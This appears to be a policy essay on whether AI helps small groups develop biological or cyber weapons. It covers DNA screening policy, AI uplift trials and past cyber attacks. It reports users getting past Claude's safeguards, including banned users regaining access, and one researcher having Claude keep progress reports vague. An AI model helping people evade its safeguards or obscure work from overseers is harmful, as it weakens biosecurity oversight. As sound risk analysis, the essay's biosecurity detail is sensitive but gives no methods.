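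Biological work requires a laboratory, equipment and supplies. Some groups can't get these, and those that can risk being noticed. Colleagues might notice someone using an employer's laboratory, and suppliers or perhaps a landlord might notice someone setting up their own. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* ("AI makes biological weapons easier to develop") reports experts' view that the work still takes practical skill, as well as equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars. Many organised groups could afford that, so the purchases may be more likely to expose a group than to be too expensive for it.

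Nobody can count on such exposure, though. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that the United States relies too much on luck, and cites unlicensed laboratories that operated until someone found them by accident. The record includes only the laboratories that were discovered, just as Grimes's scandals include only those that were exposed.

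Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, wants detection to depend less on luck. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) announces a programme on the supply of certain biological materials and on businesses that do laboratory work for others, including contract research companies and automated laboratories. Sentinel Bio also plans to develop ways to report signs of misuse to the police, which it considers an increasingly important addition to refusing service.

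A customer can keep trying after a supplier refuses an order, but the project may end if the supplier also reports the attempt. In the earlier seven-step example, retries helped an attacker far less when failures often led to discovery.

### Screening of DNA orders

Companies make DNA and RNA to order for a great deal of ordinary biology research. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes screening as a security check on these orders. The company compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer seems suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Better instructions from an AI model do not change a company's decision to reject an order.

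Many major companies already screen voluntarily, but some providers do not. In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to make screening compulsory.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains what it requires. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening tools will also report flagged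 orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not bind buyers without federal funding. A later administration could change it, and NIST's part depends on available funding. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, also deal with screening, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law that covers every supplier.

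*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel screening initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that American rules could spread screening further, because foreign companies would have to meet them to sell in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's synthesis providers, and argues that the American and Chinese governments should include screening in their talks on AI.

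Screening in late 2026 is therefore common but not universal, and the American requirement covers only part of the market. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want would-be attackers to be unsure, from public information, how any particular provider would respond, so precise figures may never be public. They accept that technical change could make screening less reliable than they had hoped, in which case they say they would put their effort elsewhere.

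### AI in place of collaborators

A team that uses AI for some of its work may need fewer people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude, the company's AI model, "in place of human software engineers" to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, each with a different job. They already had access to the hardware and experience with it, so Claude replaced only programmers. They test-fired one rocket, apparently without success. The weapons were conventional, and the case shows only that AI can do computer work for which a group might otherwise have had to recruit.

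In the invented example above, suppose that AI makes two people as capable as ten. With q at 5%, the pair's chance of success rises from 0.8% to 8.1%. That is more than twice the ten-person team's 3.6%, because the pair has eight fewer potential informers. With q at 1%, the gap is much smaller, with the pair at 9.6% and the team at 8.2%. An assessment based only on how AI improves people's skills would miss this effect on secrecy.

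A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider also has a chance to see what people ask for. Anthropic detected the Yemeni cell, banned its accounts and shared information about the threat with public and private partners. In the example, the eight people whom AI replaced would together have had a 34% chance each year of exposing the plan if q is 5%, or 8% if q is 1%. If the provider detected and stopped the pair at least that often, it would fully make up for the missing informers. But a provider can also act too late. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests, and the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

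### Anthropic's five biological cases

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

| Case | What the scientists used Claude for | What Anthropic found |
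|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Safeguards blocked the request, which led to the discovery of a service used by dozens of life scientists |
| 2 | Planning and analysis for research on how a virus adapts to mammals | Safeguards confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the help was mostly clerical |
| 3 | A complete grant application on how viruses evade the immune system, drafted in about an hour | Safeguards did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
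| 4 | A catalogue of venom toxins and a tool for optimising them | The work had an explicit medical aim and state support, and went largely unimpeded |
| 5 | The computational redesign of toxins for a national research programme | The work went largely unimpeded, and the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports |

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these cases, but the operator of the service in the first case regained access within days. The company sees the cases as evidence that research programmes linked to states of concern regularly get around its restrictions, but it does not claim that Claude has brought a biological attack closer. In 30 days of activity associated with such states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

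These cases are poor evidence about small groups, because they involved trained scientists, several of whom had state support. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw AI's help to less-skilled actors and states as its chief threat. But none of the five cases involved a novice. This may mean that few novices try, that their attempts are less noteworthy, or that the company chose other examples. The company chose the cases for being notable, and it cannot count misuse it did not notice.

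The cases do show that a provider can learn things governments don't know. They also show how hard it is to judge intent, since the same experiment may lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Suppose a million people ask an AI model about advanced biology and ten of them mean harm. A filter that catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 people, nearly all of them innocent.

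Anthropic treats an openly stated wish to cause harm as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated. Its filters may therefore work best against the untrained people AI could help most, and less well against specialists with a plausible reason for asking. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic writes that Fable 5, one of its most capable models, could give a malicious actor abilities they could not find elsewhere. The company now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help is through trusted access programmes, which verify users and their institutions much as DNA suppliers check their customers.

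### When there is no provider to notice

When a group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider can see its requests or close its account. David Heslop, a public health researcher quoted by Lianhe Zaobao, considers such models harder to control for this reason. Anthropic encountered a similar limit in a surveillance case. A consultant had used Claude to design a system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local AI models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the design but did not stop the system from working.

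In the two-person example, a capable enough private model would let the pair keep the full benefit of having fewer people who could inform on them. The remaining chances to detect them would come from the physical side of the project, including laboratories, suppliers and DNA orders. Heslop calls AI companies' safeguards only a first line of defence and wants governments to tighten controls on materials and equipment. Those controls would do little to prevent a cyber attack, which needs few physical supplies. If nobody sees the group's requests to an AI model, the next people who could notice may be the defenders of the network the group attacks.

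## How much AI helps people do biological work

The earlier example assumed that AI could make two people as capable as ten. Nobody has measured such a gain in a covert group, but researchers have tested how much AI helps people with ordinary biological work. AI has helped novices a great deal with questions they can answer on a computer, but the measured gains in the laboratory have been small or too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

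### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 and randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading LLMs (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, about half came from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

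The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to work out how to do each task and which of the available supplies to ask for. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The AI models had no safety filters, and everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

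The five tasks together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Three of them form the core of the work, because someone who fails any one of the three could not make a virus. The main measure was therefore the share of people who completed all three. The table sets that result beside the rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

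| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

AI helped most clearly with growing cells. If AI made no difference, a gap in its favour as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a gap that would arise by chance only 2.5% of the time. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because having AI may have affected whether people chose to keep attending. The researchers also compared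 the groups on several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one gap would look impressive by chance.

More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard for beginners, since people traditionally learn it beside a mentor. The result supports SecureBio's view that novices can pick up basic manual skills within weeks.

AI also seems to have helped people get further with tasks they did not finish. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers recorded. (Active Site's own summary divides the work into 17 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 16 of them.) Only people who got through the earlier steps of a task could reach the later ones, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead, and a lead on 21 steps is weaker evidence than a lead on 21 separate tests would be. In a statistical model that accounts for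 the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that head start into success, or might get stuck at the same hard step a little sooner. The AI group fell behind only on the last step of assembling DNA.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the comparison between the groups depends heavily on luck. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, 6.5% to 5.3%.

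The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rate without AI was 6.6%. They calculate that at this lower rate, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial's result, four successes out of 77 with AI and five out of 76 without it, is about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles the success rate. (This comparison uses the underlying success rate that best fits the result under each assumption.) Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the trial should still put the chance of a doubling at about 28%. The result is about 40 times as likely if AI makes no difference as it is if AI increases the success rate fivefold, so someone who thought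 those two equally likely should lower the chance of a fivefold increase from 50% to between 2% and 3%.

The trial is much more informative about how many novices succeed at all. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. If the true rate were 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 participants would be about one in a million. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated novices the most, with medians of 30% and 40%. The former weapons scientists likewise first told Ouagrham-Gormley that making an anthrax weapon would be easy.

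The Active Site trial is also relevant to the risk estimate by Righetti, who was one of the trial's senior authors. His scenario assumed that AI would raise the success rate for making an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. In the trial, a standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet-only group to about 7 points in favour of the AI group. The models of mid-2025 therefore seem to have helped less than his scenario assumed, even though biologists generally consider the virus in the trial simpler to make than influenza.

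Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combines all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI makes success less likely. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

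These estimates are better evidence than the nine completions alone, but they have two weaknesses. First, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which leaves more room for choices that affect the answer, although other versions of the model gave similar results. Second, much of the information comes from the easier tasks, where successes were common. If AI helps most with easy work, the combined figure will overstate how much it helps with the tasks an attacker would find hardest.

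The completions also suggest that novices differ a lot in ability. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so those two results were linked. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at the other two tasks, about four people would have completed all three core tasks, but nine did. The numbers are small, but they fit the earlier point that people who succeed at one step tend to succeed at others. An average over 77 people can therefore hide a few who find the work much easier.

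### Wrong advice in one task

Some participants failed because they had the wrong plan. Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, studied the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to use a computer to choose the right pieces from a set and a method that would join them.

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, or 21% of the 56, which suggests that most people failed because of poor manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, so Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used the wrong pieces and four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left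 29 of the 60 whose approach could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41%, but people who didn't choose the right plan might have done worse than that even with it. Those who chose correctly were probably more careful or better at questioning the AI, and the same qualities help in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done. Looking only at last attempts could make this problem worse, because someone who started with a workable plan, failed through clumsiness and then switched to a bad plan would count as having planned badly.

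Still, better planning could at most have roughly doubled the group's success rate in this task, and it might not have raised the rate at all. If the 31 people with unworkable approaches would all have failed even with a correct plan, the rate would have stayed at 16%. If a correct plan would have let them do half as well as the other 29, the rate would have been about 24%. If they would have matched the other 29, it would have been about 32%.

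It would have helped less with the core tasks as a whole. Only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, so at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks, unless faster success with the DNA had also left them more time to produce the virus.

Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the AI models often gave incorrect sequences and named the wrong supplies. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but those requests were correct about as often, so AI sped up planning without noticeably improving the plans.

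The participants seem to have noticed this. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Videos can show things that are hard to convey in text, such as what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they handle badly worded questions much better. That is a good reason to expect a new trial to show more uplift, particularly in planning. But 17 of the 29 people whose approach could have worked still failed. Correct advice would probably have helped some participants reach the manual work without giving them the skill to finish it.

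### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that tested an earlier model, OpenAI's o1. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. They had about three days and two attempts to carry out a common procedure with bacteria.

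Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt, bringing the totals to four with AI and two without it. The paper gives the total without AI as three, which does not match its own account of the attempts. The staff also helped people who were stuck, so the study does not measure what novices can do alone.

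The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early trials with an audio and video version of ChatGPT, the model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. These problems matter because beginners can't get advice about a particular machine from a general textbook.

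Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus on how AI helps, because people vary too much and samples are too small for tests of statistical significance. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports part of this advice, because the notebooks from one task revealed more about that task than the main comparison had. But a large randomised trial can rule out predictions that a study of ten volunteers could not, such as the failed forecast of 27%.

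### Larger gains on a computer

Early tests found that AI helped people little with planning. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 made answers about creating a biological threat at most mildly more accurate, and the difference could have been due to chance. They also cite a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI.

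More recent results are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biosecurity questions and computer tasks. The study, led by the AI data company Scale AI, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

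Ten participants without a scientific background answered questions over two months, switching between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program, and most of them did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

AI can multiply novices' accuracy and still leave them wrong on most questions. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on a personal blog, novices were right about 5% of the time without AI and 17% with it. Those rates give a ratio of 3.4, so the published 4.16 may be a ratio of odds or include a statistical adjustment. Their low accuracy with AI matters less if the questions are harder than anything an attacker would need to know, and more if an attacker would have to get a series of them right.

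Experts working without AI had also answered four of the sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so extra time may explain part of the novices' lead. AI models working alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests that people sometimes failed to ask the right question or overruled a correct answer. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

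The study has other limits. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have used AI better than an ordinary beginner would. A few found online the exact questions for two of the sets. For one long task, the researchers gave the novices the key scientific paper, which probably narrowed the gap between the two conditions. Neither the participants' experience nor the online questions seems likely to explain a fourfold difference.

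One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test from the forecasters' survey. Chan and colleagues report that the best-scoring model got 43.8% right, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists, according to METR. The scores are low partly because of the format. In the Scale AI study, each question had between four and ten statements, and an answer counted only if it identified every true one, so guessing would work at most about one time in 16.

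Outscoring experts on this test is an achievement, since troubleshooting is one of the skills that take people longest to learn. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported in 2025 that some models had overtaken PhD-level biologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. But a model that gets more than half of the test's questions wrong is still an unreliable source of advice for someone who cannot spot its mistakes.

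### Why the results differ

The Scale AI study and the Active Site trial used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models themselves are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between a fourfold gain and a gain of about 1.4 times.

One likely reason is that experts had already written the questions in most biology tests, using technical language and including the details that matter. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice the details, judge which ones are important and describe them. Hong and colleagues add that a novice may not know what to ask next.

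Participants may also have used AI badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although pictures could have helped it diagnose a problem. But participants who used AI more or uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Using AI more in the same way would probably not have changed the result much.

Manual skill is the most obvious difference, but it cannot explain everything, because the AI group in the Active Site trial often failed at choosing the right pieces of DNA, which is a computer task. In ABC-Bench, a test described by Chan and colleagues, every AI agent (a model that can plan and use software tools by itself) beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments. A laboratory robot in the same test also assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that participants in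 the Active Site trial could use too. The agents had specialist tools and a clearly defined problem, while the novices in the trial had a chat window and had to define the problem themselves.

If that explanation is right, software could close part of the gap without any improvement in the models. A program that prompts a novice for the right details and checks the AI's answer would supply some of the judgment that participants lacked. METR points out that outside developers may need months after a model's release to build such tools, so a trial with an ordinary chat window could underestimate what people will eventually be able to do with the model.

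New tests are also getting closer to real laboratory work. According to DeepTech, a Chinese technology outlet, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026. Its 100 tasks come from real experiments and require a model to interpret images and instrument readings. A model that can do this depends less on a novice's description of what went wrong, though the novice still has to produce a usable image and act on the answer.

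### Trained people and the parts nobody tested

The main studies cover different parts of the work, as the table shows, so Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing the studies' estimates of uplift.

| Study | What it measures | Who took part | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial | Planning and hands-on work over eight weeks | Novices | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the stages into one project |
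| Los Alamos pilot | Hands-on work over about three days | Novices, with help from staff | Working without help, longer projects |
| Scale AI study | Answers and plans produced on a computer | Novices, with experts for comparison | All physical work |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Diagnosis of problems described in questions | AI models and virologists, tested separately | People working with AI, all physical work |

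None of these studies tests the stages after production, which Ouagrham-Gormley considers among the hardest for weapons that do not spread by themselves. They also provide little evidence about secrecy. Participants in the Active Site trial had a legitimate laboratory, free supplies and pay for their time. A covert group would have to arrange all of this without attracting attention, so a trial could overestimate its chances of success.

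Other features of the trial suggest the opposite. Participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could do all three. METR considers it an open question whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the study.

The most important missing evidence may be about how much AI helps trained people. In Righetti's model, people with a PhD in laboratory biology carry out about 70% of attacks before AI help. If AI doubled their success rate and helped nobody else, the number of attacks would rise by about 70%. If it made everyone except the PhDs 1.4 times as likely to succeed, attacks would rise by only about 12%. A trial with novices could therefore find that AI helps them little even when it adds a lot to the risk.

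Trained people may gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, and that specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. They cite CRISPR-GPT, an AI system for gene editing that helped junior researchers carry out successful experiments. In a test Anthropic ran in 2026, biologists with PhDs planned significantly better with AI than with the internet alone, although even their best plans were not fully viable.

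Companies have reported larger gains in ordinary research. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made one laboratory protocol 79 times as efficient. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and a more efficient protocol does not make its user 79 times as likely to succeed. The result suggests that AI can improve protocols that already work, which is help that specialists can use but most novices cannot.

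No published trial appears to have compared trained biologists using AI in a laboratory with similar biologists working without it. METR explains that such a study would be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research on dangerous subjects needs closer supervision. It wants researchers to start testing designs for these studies now.

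### Trials of newer models

Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, so its results were partly out of date before anyone had analysed them. No repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026. METR proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests of each model are still a good guide. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR considers the shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than the cost.

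After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters lowered their expectations for later trials. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median forecast was for 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The forecasters' views on the danger changed less than the institute's summary suggests. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs.

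The 7% forecast came before the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect a higher success rate. But a repeat of the same size would do little to settle the question. Seven percent of 77 people is about five, one more than succeeded in 2025. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

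## Why the most demanding cyber attacks have needed organisations

Cyber attacks don't require a wet lab, but the most ambitious ones on record came from states that could call on many kinds of specialist. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (DeSombre, Campobasso and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to the United States and Israel. Its developers tailored it to the equipment at that one site and kept updating it, which probably required close cooperation between the two countries' intelligence services.

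### What Stuxnet cost

Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, concludes in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the Iranian nuclear programme back by less than three months. This is a shorter version, for policymakers, of *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), in which she used a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet to test the belief of many officials and analysts that cyberspace favours the attacker. For each side, she subtracted the cost of the operation from its value.

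Skilled labour made up most of the cost on both sides, and the attackers' main expense was intelligence. To damage the centrifuges in secret, they had to know how the plant's engineers controlled the pressure inside them. Slayton points out that computers generally don't hold this kind of detail. Engineers pass much of it to one another without writing it down, so an attacker needs spies on the ground, who are expensive and may get caught. Like work on biological weapons, such an attack depends on tacit knowledge, but here the victim's engineers hold it.

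Slayton accepts that attackers have one built-in advantage. A large computer system contains many flaws, and defenders are unlikely to fix them all before an attacker finds one to exploit. But defenders have full access to their own systems, and a well-run organisation can check its software for common errors and keep it up to date. She thinks attackers have succeeded mostly because their goals were fairly simple and their victims managed security badly.

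Her comparison of the two sides' costs doesn't show what a small group can do, because whether three people can afford an attack depends on what it costs, not on how that compares with the cost of defence. The skills the money bought are more relevant. A handful of people is unlikely to include hackers, spies and experts on uranium enrichment, so the case supports the argument from difficulty, at least for secret sabotage of a guarded plant. Slayton also warns against complacency. Both sides valued the outcome far above what they spent, and a determined attacker may be willing to pay for such an attack.

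A reviewer for ISSF, a forum on international security, objected to Slayton's focus on the costs of one enormous operation against an isolated and hardened plant. Slayton replied, also in ISSF, that such attacks were on the rise, and cited the blackouts that Russia caused in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016. Those attackers also worked for a state, so the blackouts are weak evidence that a small group could do the same.

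*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars lean towards the view that cyberspace favours attackers, but have reached no consensus. Some of the disagreement comes from treating different goals alike. In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe separates spying and disruption from operations that degrade a system's ability to work, and argues that degrading a system takes enough skill to favour the defender. *Deception and Detection* argues that defenders have more to gain from AI automation than attackers do.

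### The staff of a state cyber force

Smeets (2022) reports in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* that more than 40 states have publicly set up some form of military cyber command, but he thinks few people appreciate how much time and money an effective one takes. It needs testers and system administrators as well as people who find flaws, write programs and run operations. It also needs strategists to decide what an operation is meant to achieve, lawyers to review it, and linguists and country specialists to work out how people in the target organisation will react. Some personnel work undercover abroad. For Stuxnet, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped collect intelligence about the target centrifuges.

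A small group could do without several of these people, just as it would not need to meet the military standards at Stepnogorsk. It has no legal department to satisfy and no allies to consult. Smeets describes a permanent force that can carry out many operations, while a small group may want to carry out only one. But the group would still need more than programmers, because somebody has to understand the target and test the program before using it. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who considers it harder to know what a tool will encounter inside a network than to find a flaw.

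Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than staffing. Smeets reports that the Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election, a sum that many organised groups could afford. In an earlier article, *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?*, he quotes a military cyber commander who said the main problem was "people, people, people". Smeets finds that attacks are getting cheaper as programmers make fewer mistakes with practice and reuse earlier work, but that better defences and competition for skilled staff are making them more expensive.

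### Simple methods against weak defences

Many targets are easy enough that an attacker doesn't need a large staff. Ben Buchanan argues in the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* that people too often treat success as proof of sophistication. Using the least sophisticated method that works saves attackers time and money, and it lets them keep their best tools secret until a target requires them. Researchers believe that the Equation group, which was probably a division of the US National Security Agency (NSA), used one of its most advanced tools only five times. According to Smeets, Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit, has said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without using secret flaws.

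Victims have reasons to exaggerate their attackers' skill. A company that blames a brilliant attacker looks less careless to its customers and may have a better insurance claim. In 2015 the British telecommunications company TalkTalk called one of several break-ins "sophisticated and coordinated". Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old during their investigation, and the regulator fined the company a record amount for failing to take basic precautions.

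Buchanan still thinks that skill matters against well-defended targets. He considers sophistication a reasonable proxy for effectiveness there, because cruder attacks are easier to detect and less likely to last. Difficulty therefore protects mainly these targets. The remaining danger depends on how much harm an attacker can do through poorly defended ones, which include many hospitals.

### Mirai, WannaCry and NotPetya

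In 2016 three young Americans built Mirai, a network of hijacked devices such as cameras and home routers, and used it to overwhelm other computers with traffic. They also rented it out, according to *3 Plead Guilty in Mirai Botnet-Related Charges* (Davis, 2017). *Mirai botnet perpetrators plead guilty* (FCW, 2017) puts the network at more than 300,000 devices and cites court documents that date the start of the group's work to August 2016. The three were 20 and 21 when the Justice Department announced their guilty pleas in December 2017.

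The three had no state backing, but they were experienced. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports that two of them, Paras Jha and Josiah White, had founded a company that sold protection against this kind of attack. In late 2016 Mirai helped cripple websites such as Netflix and Twitter, according to The Washington Times (2017). The Justice Department did not mention that attack in its announcement, and somebody else may have carried it out. Jha had posted the program's source code on a criminal forum that autumn, and other criminals have used versions of it since.

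WannaCry, which spread in May 2017, was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. American officials put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly billions, across more than 150 countries. The Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* (2018) accuses Park Jin Hyok of involvement in the attack. Prosecutors allege that he belonged to a hacking team sponsored by the North Korean government and worked for over a decade for a front company affiliated with military intelligence.

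The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), which was not a specific target. The program locked devices in only 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption without an infection, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, and hospitals in five areas had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption could have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way that same evening to stop the program from locking devices.

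The head of the National Audit Office called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic security could have prevented. The NHS's technology body had warned organisations in March and April to update their software, and every infected organisation had either failed to do so or was using a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Tom Bossert, an adviser to President Trump, told a White House briefing that the pattern of damage around the world reflected the victims' defences rather than the attackers' intent. WannaCry also worked badly as ransomware, despite the enormous harm it did. Bossert doubted that the attackers had made much money, because victims stopped paying once they heard that payment did not unlock their computers.

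NotPetya followed in June 2017. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) describes the indictment of six members of one unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Four allegedly wrote parts of NotPetya, and all six allegedly worked on the unit's other operations. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* (2018) states that the program mainly targeted Ukraine's government, financial and energy sectors, but that its indiscriminate design caused it to spread to businesses elsewhere in Europe and in Russia.

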